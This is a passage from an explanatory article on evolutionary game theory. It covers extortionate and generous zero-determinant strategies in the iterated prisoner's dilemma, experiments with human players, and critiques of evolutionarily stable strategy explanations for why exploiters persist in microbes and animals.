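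| Extortioner and partner | (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1) in that round | The same, divided by 26 | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| cooperates, defects | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| defects, cooperates | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column matches the changes in the extortioner's chance of cooperating, which average zero, so the quantity in the second column must average zero too. The extortioner's surplus over 1 is therefore always three times its partner's.

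Tit-for-tat is the limiting case with χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, so two players' scores end up equal when one of them uses it. By choosing different probabilities, a player can fix its partner's score at any value between 1 and 3, but it cannot fix its own score in this way.

### Why a partner that adapts ends up cooperating

If the partner cooperates in every round, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The partner averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner about 3.73. If the partner instead tosses a coin in every round, the partner averages about 1.52 and the extortioner about 2.56. If the partner always defects, both get 1.

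A partner that cares only about its own score therefore does best by giving in. It always gets a quarter of the pair's combined surplus, so it can raise its own score only by raising the total, and most of the loss in that total comes from rounds in which both defect. The partner still scores far below the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, so it is being exploited.

A partner that makes small adjustments can move from constant defection to full cooperation. If it cooperates once and then goes back to defecting, it loses 1 point in the round where it cooperates. The extortioner responds by cooperating with probability 7/26, and once it has cooperated it continues with probability 1/2 in each round, so the partner can expect 7/13 of a round of cooperation. A full round would give the partner 5 points instead of 1, so its expected gain is about 2.15 points, more than the point it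 lost. Press and Dyson didn't prove that small improvements always lead to full cooperation, but in numerical trials with an extortion factor of 5, every partner reached it, ending with 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94.

An extortioner can demand only so much, because a higher extortion factor, χ, gives the partner less reason to cooperate. As χ grows, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 4.33 while the partner's falls towards 1. A longer memory doesn't help the partner, since any strategy with a longer memory has the same effect on the extortioner's score as some strategy that remembers only the previous round.

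Extortion does not require an endless game either. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) worked out which relations a player can enforce when future rounds count for less, in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*. Fewer relations are enforceable as the discount factor δ falls, and remembering more than one round gives the player no more control. With the payoffs used here, an extortion factor of 3 requires δ to be at least 9/13, or about 0.69. The extortioner must also defect in the first round.

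The partner can refuse by defecting. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. If the partner defects, it gives up its small surplus and the extortioner loses three times as much. Defecting makes sense if the extortioner might then lower its demand, but is futile if the extortioner never changes its strategy.

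Once its partner always cooperates, the extortioner has its own reason to change strategy, since constant defection would earn it 5 points a round instead of 3.73. A partner that kept adapting would then start defecting too, and both would earn 1. Extortion therefore requires the extortioner to commit to neither taking more nor accepting less. Commitment can also help the partner. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies that lead an extortioner to offer a fair split if it adjusts its demands for its own benefit.

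### Extortion fails the ESS test

When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each player's surplus must be three times the other's. Both can be true only if neither has any surplus, so they earn 1 each. The long-run average payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Against extortioner | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 3.73 | 1 | 1 |
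| **ALLC** | 1.91 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **ALLD** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **TFT** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In a population of extortioners, a rare unconditional cooperator earns 1.91, while the extortioners earn 1 because they nearly always meet each other. Extortion is therefore not an evolutionarily stable strategy, and it isn't even in Nash equilibrium with itself, although the cooperator earns less than the extortioner whenever the two meet.

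Between extortioners and ALLC alone, the payoffs (3.73, 3, 1.91 and 1) are ordered as in a snowdrift game. Each type does better than the other when rare, and the population settles at 4/9 extortioners and 5/9 cooperators, all averaging about 2.5. Extortioners can therefore coexist stably with the cooperators they exploit, which ALLD can't do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a rare ALLD player averages 3.2 in this mixture, because it gets more than an extortioner does from cooperators and the same from extortioners. ALLD can therefore invade and wipe out the cooperators that the extortioners' more moderate exploitation had let survive.

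The word "dominate" in Press and Dyson's title is therefore easy to misread. By an evolutionary opponent they meant a single player adjusting its own strategy to raise its own score, and they noted that natural selection in a population isn't quite the same thing. The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, admired the discovery but disagreed with commentators who thought it overturned the success of tit-for-tat. He cited a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about 20 strategies, in which an extortioner with a factor of 2 won more matches but scored fewer points than every other strategy except ALLD. Selection in a population depends on total payoff, so winning many matches narrowly with low scores gives a strategy little advantage.

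### Winning every match and dying out

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) demonstrated the same problem with a strategy related to extortion, an "enforcer" that holds every partner to 2 points. Against win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), the enforcer averages about 2.45 to its partner's 2, so it wins the match. But two WSLS players earn 3 each, while two enforcers earn only 2 each. Under the replicator equation, WSLS eliminated the enforcers even when they started as 90% of the population. Simulations with 1,024 individuals, each playing eight randomly chosen others, gave much the same result.

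Enforcers can displace ALLD once they exceed 20% of the population if they carry a recognisable tag and cooperate with anyone who has it. The threshold rises to 69% against defectors who also recognise and cooperate with each other. Adami and Hintze expected any such advantage to be short-lived, because rivals could evolve to copy the tag.

An extortioner would benefit even more from recognizing its own kind. With an extortion factor of 3, it would earn 3 against another extortioner like itself, while any strategy it could tell apart from itself would earn at most 1.91 against it. It would be an ESS as long as no other strategy could forge the tag. But everyone in a population of such players would cooperate, leaving nobody to extort, so the strategy's stability would again fail to explain how exploitation persists.

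### Extortion as a step towards cooperation

Extortioners earn the same as ALLD players in a population of defectors, so their numbers can drift upwards. With the payoffs in the table above, ALLC can spread once extortioners exceed 11/21 of such a population, or about 52%. Extortion thus makes possible an indirect invasion by cooperators, in the sense used in the previous section.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found a similar effect in simulated donation games with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. When only ALLD and WSLS were available, defectors made up most of the population at every size they tried. Adding either TFT or extortioners with a factor of 2 let WSLS prevail in sufficiently large populations. Either strategy could replace ALLD by drift and then lose to WSLS, and extortioners were never the most common type.

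They then allowed every memory-one strategy and introduced ten million random mutants one at a time. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. This is easiest to understand in a population of two, where outscoring one's partner means outscoring everyone else. As populations grew, strategies resembling WSLS took over and average payoffs rose.

When players interact only with their neighbours, whether extortion survives depends on how they change strategy. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, simulated between 10,000 and a million players on grids and other networks. When players imitated more successful neighbours, extortion always died out. When they instead considered a random strategy and tended to adopt it if it would earn more against their current neighbours, ALLD,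 ALLC, TFT, WSLS and extortion could all persist together. On regular networks, this happened only if cooperating reduced a player's own payoff by enough. In a repeating cycle, defectors spread among WSLS players, extortioners drifted in among the defectors, and cooperators took hold among the extortioners. Extortioners remained a small part of the population, and raising their extortion factor made little difference. Extortion lasted in these simulations because players could adopt strategies that none of their neighbours used.

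### When the victims belong to another population

Extortioners limit each other's success only if they play each other, which they never do in a relationship between two species, such as a host and the microbes living inside it.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts, starting with unconditional cooperation on both sides. When the two species evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting in a typical run. In another run, symbionts evolved 500 times faster than hosts and gained at first by cooperating less with them. But over many host generations, the hosts evolved extortion, the symbionts adapted by cooperating, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

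A host lineage that evolves slowly is in effect committed to its strategy, and its symbionts can only adapt to it. The slower-evolving species gets the larger share, which biologists call the Red King effect. This is the strongest theoretical case for lasting extortion, since the victims persist because cooperating is their best available response. But the effect requires two separate populations and a large difference in how fast they evolve, and the ordinary one-population models used to define an ESS have neither.

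### Generous strategies do better

The same algebra produces strategies that accept the worse side of an unequal relation. Instead of claiming a multiple of the partner's surplus over mutual defection, a generous strategy takes on a multiple of the partner's loss relative to mutual cooperation:

3 − s_X = χ(3 − s_Y).

With a factor of 2, one such strategy always cooperates after its partner cooperates. It cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated and its partner defected, and with probability 1/4 if both defected. Against ALLD it averages 0.78 and the defector averages 1.89, so they lose 2.22 and 1.11 relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. The generous player never outscores its partner, but two generous players earn 3 each, while a defector among them earns only 1.89.

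In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) asked which zero-determinant strategies can persist in a finite population. They called a resident strategy robust if no mutant has a better chance of replacing it than a neutral mutant would. Under weak selection in donation games, the robust ones are all generous, but only up to a limit. The generous player's loss can be at most twice its partner's in a large population, and about 1.97 times in a population of 100.

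The factor of two comes from the one-third rule. Suppose that when a mutant meets a resident, the mutant scores x points less than it would under mutual cooperation, and the resident scores y points less. Residents already cooperate fully with each other, and mutants can at best do the same. Under the rule, selection then favours the mutant only if y is greater than 2x.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated evolution among all memory-one strategies. Except in very small populations, the population spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict, and much less time than chance near extortion. Populations of 100 that began with extortion and could use only zero-determinant strategies evolved to become generous. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund had emphasized WSLS more. Whether WSLS or generosity does better depends on population size, mutation and the available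 strategies. Both studies suggest that extortion is unlikely to last in a single large population.

### People punish extortion at their own expense

People don't have to behave like the adapting partner in Press and Dyson's theory. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program, at 10 cents a point, without telling them that their partner was a program. The programs were extortionate or generous, with factors of 3 or 1.5, and against every program a student could earn the most by always cooperating.

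The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, as the theory guarantees, but earned less than the generous programs, which let the students outscore them. The program with an extortion factor of 3 averaged 19.2 cents a round, when full cooperation would have given it about 37. Its generous counterpart averaged 23.7. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

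Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as hard to figure out and offered similar rewards for cooperating. This suggests that students who refused to cooperate with the extortioners hadn't simply failed to see that cooperation was profitable.

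McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the data to separate these explanations. Students began by cooperating about 31% of the time. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the strongly generous program and 33% with the strongly extortionate one. Simulated learners designed to raise only their own payoff learned to cooperate with both. Learners designed to narrow large payoff gaps, and to raise the pair's total payoff when the gap was small, did not cooperate fully with extortioners, matching the students' behaviour.

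McAvoy and colleagues also let the two ways of learning compete in a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Purely selfish learning won if selection acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps. After more than about 60, learning that took fairness into account displaced it from any starting point. This weakens the original argument for extortion, because Press and Dyson showed what happens to a partner that only tries to raise its own score, and selection need not preserve such partners.

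### What makes people give in

Fairness may matter less when the other party is a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired 256 students with the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs from the 2014 experiment. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether students knew their partner was a computer.

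Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. In that case the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and over the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13 points, slightly more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Students who knew about the computer but played only 60 rounds gave both programs about the same score. Those who didn't know gave the generous program more points, even over 500 rounds. Time to learn was therefore not enough by itself, and people gave in when they also had no reason to think that refusing would teach anyone a lesson.

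These experiments fixed the extortioner's behaviour in advance. Whether people will choose to extort each other seems to depend heavily on incentives. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both could win a 10-euro bonus for earning at least 10% more than their partner. Without the bonus, students cooperated in 55% of their moves, and several played much like generous strategies. With it, cooperation fell to 35%, and some players behaved like extortioners. Their partners often retaliated, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than the generous players did, and only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. Paying people for earning more than their partner mimics conditions in a very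 small population, where relative success is what counts.

Power over partners can have a similar effect without any bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one student, the central player, play two others at once. In some groups, the central player could replace one of the two with a waiting player after every ten rounds. Partners who cooperated half the time or less were replaced 51% of the time, compared with 17% for more cooperative ones. Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if it cooperated clearly less than its partners while still making cooperation profitable for them. By this definition, 1 of the 17 central players who could not replace partners was an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who could.

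These extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game and their partners 16.1, while both sides averaged 22.1 in groups without an extortioner. Students chose whether to extort, so part of the difference may reflect who was in which group. Even the extortioners earned less than the 30 cents they would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. Partners who resisted could lose their place, which made refusal far more costly than in an ordinary two-player game.

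Extortion can also become an equilibrium if the partner can monitor it. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) used a trust game in which only one side gains by defecting on a cooperator. That side can extort by cooperating just often enough to keep the other's trust. Students kept their roles but met a new partner in each round. When the trusting side saw only its partner's choice in the previous round, none of the 27 students in the stronger role averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. When it saw how often its partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of 29 exceeded that payoff. When students committed to a strategy in advance instead of choosing in every round, 17 of 29 exceeded it.

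It is hard to tell from a single defection whether a player is taking a tolerable share or everything. If the weaker player can see a partner's past moves, it can accept one who cooperates three times out of four and refuse one who cooperates less. The extortioner then has a reason not to take more, which it lacks in Press and Dyson's original game.

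## The view that evolutionary stability is the wrong explanation

The theories of reciprocity, coexistence, cycles and extortion use the same procedure. A theorist lists some strategies, writes down the payoff each earns against the others, and works out which populations selection would preserve. Critics of this procedure think the payoffs leave out too much and that the choice of strategies often determines the result. They also point out that exploiters can persist where no exploitative strategy is stable.

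### Growth outside the game

Under the replicator equation, one type reproduces faster than another only because of the interaction. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that this is so often false in nature that the equation's standard predictions mislead biologists. They start instead from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to track the populations of competing species, or of predators and prey.

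Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of cooperators and defectors. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which each type grows when it is rare and meets nobody, and let aᵢⱼ be the effect of one individual of type j on the growth of type i. Then

dn₁/dt = n₁(r₁ + a₁₁n₁ + a₁₂n₂)

dn₂/dt = n₂(r₂ + a₂₁n₁ + a₂₂n₂).

If N is the total population, x the share of cooperators, and f₁ and f₂ the average payoffs from the game, the share changes according to

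dx/dt = N x(1 − x)[(r₁ − r₂)/N + f₁ − f₂].

When r₁ equals r₂, the first term in the square brackets disappears, leaving the replicator equation multiplied by N, which affects only the speed of change. When the growth rates differ, the direction of change depends on population size, so no equation that contains only the shares can predict it.

Tarnita and Traulsen argue that the extra term need not be negligible for microbes, even though N is enormous. The term matters most where the game favours neither type, and there even a small difference in growth can decide the outcome. In a very large population, each individual also usually has a tiny effect on the others, so the game's contribution is small too.

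Their main example uses these effects on growth:

| | Each cooperator present | Each defector present |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on a cooperator** | −3 | −5 |
| **Effect on a defector** | +1 | −4 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5. If both types have a growth rate of 1, defectors drive cooperators extinct, as the replicator equation predicts.

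Cooperators can persist alongside defectors if their growth rate, r₁, is high enough. Defectors on their own level off at a density of 1/4, where the harm they do each other offsets their growth rate of 1. A rare cooperator among them grows at r₁ − 5/4, so cooperators can invade if r₁ exceeds 5/4. Defectors can always invade a population of cooperators. With r₁ = 2, cooperators settle at a density of 3/17 and defectors at 5/17, so cooperators make up 37.5% of the population.

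This is lasting exploitation in a supposed prisoner's dilemma. Defectors reduce the density of cooperators from 2/3 to about 0.18, and are themselves more numerous than they would be alone. Tarnita and Traulsen think even the words "cooperator" and "defector" are misleading here, because they call to mind a theory that no longer applies. They interpret the coexistence of enzyme-producing yeast with non-producers the same way, since producers keep about 1% of the sugar they release.

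The prediction fails even worse if exploiters can't survive alone, so that r₂ is negative while r₁ is positive. Defection can then never take over, whatever the payoffs, and the population ends up either mixed or all cooperators. Unequal growth also changes how cycles can arise. If three types beat each other as in rock–paper–scissors and grow equally fast, the cycle can't arise through rare mutants appearing one at a time, because one of any two types eliminates the other. In Tarnita and Traulsen's example, raising one type's growth rate from 1 to 2.5 lets two types coexist until the third appears.

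A defender of the ESS can accept all of this, because the mistake was to treat the payoffs in the table as fitness. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) bases the concept on invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant's whole lineage among the residents. Invasion fitness depends on everything that affects births and deaths, including growth outside the game. A resident strategy is stable if every mutant lineage shrinks relative to the residents. Checking whether r₁ − 5/4 is positive is a test of this kind, and it correctly shows that defection stops being stable when r₁ exceeds 5/4.

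One can also put the growth rates into the table. As Tarnita and Traulsen acknowledge, Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund showed that a Lotka–Volterra system with unequal growth rates is equivalent to a replicator equation with one additional strategy. For the example with r₁ = 2, the enlarged game is:

| | Against empty space | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty space** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
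| **Cooperator** | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Empty space, cooperators and defectors all earn zero when they make up 68%, 12% and 20% of the population, so cooperators are again 37.5% of the living. This mixture meets the ESS conditions, so the coexistence that seemed to refute the theory is an ESS of a larger game that counts empty space as a type. The Max Planck Society's *New Study Calls for a Rethink of Cooperation in Biology* (2025) fairly describes this extra type as artificial. Argasinski and Broom (2017), in *Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics*, avoid the extra type by adding an average background rate for everything that happens outside the game.

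Ecological models also face the problem of what to include. In *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) proved that species that all help each other, but would each die out alone, can never coexist stably if they interact only in pairs. Adding interactions among more than two individuals at once can make coexistence possible.

So the criticism is strong against predictions made from payoffs alone, especially for microbes, but weak against the idea of resistance to invasion. Tarnita and Traulsen make an exception for human social behaviour, where they consider the replicator equation as suitable as the alternatives.

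### Who picks the strategies

A theorist who measures fitness perfectly still has to decide which strategies compete. García and Traulsen showed that including only ALLC, ALLD and TFT overstates cooperation. They compared simulated populations limited to these three strategies with populations that could use all eight strategies that respond only to a partner's last move. In both, members imitated successful players and occasionally tried a strategy at random. The eight strategies are the possible combinations of cooperating or defecting in the first round, after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects.

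The short list's bias towards cooperation is clearest when selection is weak, because random experimentation then makes all strategies about equally common. The full list is balanced, and it includes strategies that most modellers would discard, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, which can become about as common as ALLD. The overall effect on cooperation was modest, and under very strong selection TFT and ALLD were again the most common strategies.

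In other models, the list of allowed strategies matters far more. García and Traulsen discuss a game in which players can contribute to a common fund, free-ride on it, or stay out for a small fixed income. Some contributors also pay to punish free-riders. With only those four strategies, punishers are the most common type and cooperation is high. But people sometimes punish contributors too. If the model lets anyone punish anyone, there are 24 strategies and cooperation collapses. If players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain and the original result returns.

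Reputation provides a similar case. When players decide whom to help by looking at reputations, and everyone uses the same rule for judging who deserves a good one, populations can cooperate a great deal. But if the 16 possible rules for judging can evolve alongside the four ways of acting on a reputation, cooperation collapses. Players who behave identically can judge others differently, so their standards drift.

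García and Traulsen propose three principles for choosing strategies:

1. Include all strategies of the same complexity, so that the list doesn't favour one outcome.
2. Spell out the interaction, including who can observe, punish or avoid whom.
3. Tie the assumptions to well-established observations.

They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, could help search lists too long to write out. But its results can depend on technical settings unrelated to the game.

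A modeller studying exploitation risks leaving out the victim's best defence. For example, Hawks and Doves coexist only if the model excludes Bourgeois, the strategy of fighting as an owner and yielding as an intruder.

García and Traulsen ask for a robustness check on the small models, but they don't regard those models as wrong. Some results pass the check, as the nine-strategy punishment game shows. A longer list of strategies isn't automatically more realistic, because whether a hunter who stays at home can be punished is an empirical question. Some results don't depend on a list at all, such as the proofs that defection is the only ESS of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and that no mixed ESS of the repeated game contains ALLD. The complaint applies mainly to simulations and to claims that a particular mixture will last.

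### Exploiters without a stable strategy

Even if the payoffs and the list are both right and exploiters are present in every generation, selection may not be what keeps them there.

The simplest alternative explanation is mutation. If exploiters reproduce less than others by a fraction s, and new ones arise by mutation at a rate μ, their share of the population settles at about μ/s. In a TFT population with δ = 0.9, a defector earns 14 and everyone else earns 30, so if one newborn in a thousand is a defector by mutation, defectors stay at about 0.2% of the population. Mutation can maintain many more exploiters when exploiting is only slightly disadvantageous. For example, a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000 and a disadvantage of 0.1% give a share of about 10%.

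Van Dyken, Linksvayer and Wade (2011), in *Kin Selection–Mutation Balance*, propose a balance between kin selection and mutation as the null hypothesis for cheating, to be ruled out before considering other explanations. They consider helping among relatives, which selection favours when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss of fitness. They find that if the effects on fitness simply add up, selection is never strong enough to eliminate the cheats that mutation keeps producing. Relatedness can still keep cheats rare, as Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) argue in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*.

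Migration works the same way but can be much faster. If 5% of each generation in the TFT population comes from a place where everybody defects, defectors make up just under 10% of the population, and that share stays the same from year to year.

Both explanations rely on evolutionary stability, so they don't compete with it. Selection can remove arriving exploiters only if the residents resist invasion. An ESS analysis then explains why exploiters are few, but mutation or migration is needed to explain why there are any. The analysis can't support the claim that exploiting must be a successful strategy just because exploiters never go away.

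A changing environment is a more serious rival explanation, but it only delays the loss of either cooperators or defectors. Suppose defectors have a 1% advantage for 50 generations and a 1% disadvantage for the next 50. Starting from an even split, their share rises to about 62% and then returns to 50%. Both types remain common during this time, although neither benefits from being rare. Unless the good and bad periods cancel exactly, the type with the better long-run average eventually replaces the other, and even if they do cancel, chance eventually removes one.

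The environment can also favour whichever type is already common. *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* (Morgan, Quigley and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which cheats could fail to invade cooperators that were adapting to new conditions. If 99% of the bacteria are cooperators, a beneficial mutation is 99 times as likely to occur in a cooperator as in a cheat, and that cooperator's descendants then spread at the cheats' expense.

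Van Cleve handles regular changes by averaging a mutant's growth over the whole cycle. In one model he describes, the environment switches every 50 generations and the evolving trait is the mutation rate. A rate of about 1 in 50 is stable when the gene that controls it is always inherited together with the gene under selection. The more often reproduction separates the two genes, the lower the stable rate, until it drops abruptly to zero. An ESS can therefore exist in an environment that never stops changing, if the changes are regular enough to average.

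Selection within groups can also oppose selection between groups. In the model of *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, cheats reproduce faster than the cooperators in their group, but groups with more cooperators are more likely to survive. The appearance of cheats can even be essential for the cooperators' long-term survival. Invasion fitness still applies here, because it includes a lineage's success both within and between groups.

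### An arms race over manipulation

In all these cases, cheating means doing less than one's share. Liu, West and Wild (2022), in *The evolution of manipulative cheating*, asked what happens if individuals can also make others do more. For instance, an ant lineage might bias a colony towards raising that lineage's larvae as queens.

Each individual in their model divides its effort among reproducing (z), manipulating groupmates (x) and suppressing manipulation by others (u). Whatever remains contributes to the group. With primes for groupmates and bars for group averages, its fitness is

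w = [z + (1 − u′ᵇ)xᵃz′ − (1 − uᵇ)x′ᵃz]/z̄ × (1 − z̄ − x̄ − ū).

The part before the multiplication sign is the individual's share of the group's output. This share is its own reproductive effort, plus what it takes from others, minus what they take from it. The part after the sign is the output itself, which falls as members put more effort into themselves and the conflict. The exponents a and b determine how quickly extra effort becomes less useful. If both are 0.5, an effort of 0.09 on manipulation diverts 30% of a groupmate's reproductive effort. A groupmate who puts 0.04 into suppression blocks a fifth of this and loses 24% instead.

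When there is one way to manipulate and one way to suppress manipulation, populations settle at an ESS with some of each. All three kinds of effort are lower when group members are more closely related. In a population where everyone manipulates equally, each individual takes as much as it loses, so nobody comes out ahead and the effort leaves the group worse off. Stable manipulation, like stable defection, therefore doesn't imply that some individuals profit at others' expense.

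Two ways of manipulating, each needing its own countermeasure, can prevent the population from settling. When relatedness was below 1/6 and extra effort lost its value at an intermediate rate, selfishness and manipulation sometimes rose and fell in turn. In one set of simulations, the cycle lasted about 815 generations. Liu and colleagues explain that the two kinds of effort are about equally beneficial, so small disturbances can shift the balance between them. The cycles stopped when recombination reshuffled the traits between individuals, so they are more likely in asexual species.

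New forms of manipulation that appear one after another produce an arms race that recombination doesn't stop:

1. A new form of manipulation spreads because nobody can resist it.
2. Selfishness declines, since others divert much of the reproductive effort it involves.
3. A mutation that blocks the new manipulation spreads.
4. Manipulation stops being worth the effort, and selfishness recovers.
5. Another form of manipulation appears.

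Victims of manipulation would do better to resist, and their descendants eventually do, but exploitation persists in the meantime because resistance takes time to evolve. Victims of extortion, by contrast, do best by giving in.

However, Liu and colleagues supplied the innovations themselves, introducing ten forms of manipulation at chosen times and the matching suppressor 400 generations after each. They also made suppression extremely efficient, so that an effort of 0.001 would block about 93% of the manipulation. The simulation shows how a steady supply of new forms of manipulation could keep exploitation going, but not whether such a supply exists in nature. ESS theory can't predict that supply either, but it can describe where a population settles if the supply stops, as happens in the version with a single mechanism.

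### Unreachable equilibria and adjustable payoffs

The ESS conditions don't cover how a population reaches a stable state, so selection may lead away from an ESS, as it did from zero effort in the joint-project example. Van Cleve reports that biologists sometimes call such an ESS a "Garden of Eden". The opposite case matters more for exploitation, because selection may also lead a population towards a strategy that isn't an ESS, where mutants on either side of it can invade. The population then splits into two types, which is called evolutionary branching. If one type contributes more than the other, exploiters and victims can arise together from a uniform population at a strategy that isn't an ESS.

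The defence is that long-term evolution and the ESS conditions agree in some circumstances. Van Cleve describes a proof for large, randomly mating populations in which two genes determine how often individuals choose between two behaviours. If no new mutation can invade such a population, its average behaviour is an ESS. The proof assumes that mutations are rare and that payoffs are linear in the probability of each behaviour. With three or more behaviours, the agreement can fail. The result also does not guarantee that a population will reach the ESS from every starting point.

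Payoffs fitted after the fact are harder to defend. Suppose a biologist observes that 25% of the animals in a population attack their opponents, and explains this as a Hawk–Dove equilibrium. The equilibrium share of Hawks is b/c, where b is the value of the prize and c is the cost of injury, so the biologist can match the observation by assuming that the prize is worth a quarter of the cost. If 40% had attacked, a ratio of 0.4 would have fitted just as well. Because the payoffs can be chosen to fit any share, matching the observed one is no evidence for the explanation.

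In *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game*, Argasinski and Broom (2012) argue that part of the difficulty is that modellers seldom specify the units of "benefit" and "cost", which makes it unclear how anyone could test their theories. Argasinski and Broom recommend counting births and deaths. If a biologist estimates b and c that way before looking at how often animals attack, the Hawk–Dove model makes a testable prediction. The model also predicts that doubling the cost of injury will halve the share of Hawks, provided the old cost already exceeded the benefit.

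### Telling an equilibrium from its rivals

A constant share of exploiters is compatible with almost every explanation above, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

| Explanation | Rare exploiters | After a sharp fall in exploiters | Genes for exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable mixture** | do better than their victims | the survivors multiply | old variants persist side by side |
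| **Mutation against selection** | do worse | new mutants replace them | many rare, mostly young variants |
| **Migration** | do worse locally | immigrants replace them | variants match those of the source population |
| **Changing environment** | do better or worse with current conditions | no particular share returns | the pattern depends on the history of changes |
| **Arms race** | do better until resistance spreads | recovery depends on how many can resist | one variant after another sweeps through |

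An experimenter can test for an advantage when rare by mixing exploiters and cooperators in different proportions and comparing how fast each type grows. In a stable mixture, each type must grow faster than the other when it is rare. An advantage for rare exploiters alone isn't enough, since rare defectors also outgrow cooperators in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where they eventually take over.

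The test also doesn't show why rarity is advantageous. Tarnita and Traulsen's two types both invade when rare because cooperators grow faster outside the game. Growing each type alone as well as in mixtures would help to distinguish this from a true snowdrift game. Both measurements are necessary because interactions in a mixed population can hide or mimic differences in growth, as *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes* (2025) explains. *Nonadaptive Processes Can Create the Appearance of Facultative Cheating in Microbes* (Smith, Van Dyken and Velicer, 2014) also warns against inferring that a strain evolved to exploit others just because it does well only in their company.

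Exploiters' return after a disturbance does not by itself show that a mixture is stable, because recurrent mutation can also restore them. Suppose exploiters make up 1% of a population and an experimenter cuts them to 0.1%. If they have a 10% advantage when rare, they are back near 1% in about 24 generations. If they instead have a 5% disadvantage and mutation produces one per 2,000 births, their share also climbs back towards 1%, making up half the loss in about 14 generations. The two cases differ in where the new exploiters come from. In a stable mixture they descend from the survivors, whereas in the other case most come from new mutations. Sealing off the population similarly tests for migration, since exploiters who depend on immigration should then disappear.

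Genes can preserve evidence from periods much longer than an experiment. A figure by Elizabeth Ostrowski and colleagues, reproduced by Newswise, contrasts three histories of cheating genes. In an arms race, new variants for cheating and resistance repeatedly sweep through the population. In a stalemate, cheating becomes established but does not take over. In the third, cheating mutations keep appearing, but selection quickly removes them.

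Each history should leave a different pattern in the DNA around the genes involved. Variants that have coexisted for a very long time both remain reasonably common and accumulate many small differences in neighbouring DNA. A recent sweep leaves few differences there, because everyone inherits the same stretch of DNA from the individual in which the successful mutation arose. Mutations that selection soon removes are rare and have had little time to accumulate differences. Ancient variation is therefore good evidence against a simple balance of mutation and selection. It is weaker evidence for an ESS, since an oscillating conflict that never eliminates either variant could leave much the same pattern.

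## Do exploiters gain most when rare? Evidence from microbes and animals

In a stable mixture, exploiters must do better than their victims when rare and worse when common. Microbiologists can measure both in mixed cultures. If cheats make up a share x₁ at the start and x₂ at the end, their relative fitness is

v = x₂(1 − x₁) / [x₁(1 − x₂)],

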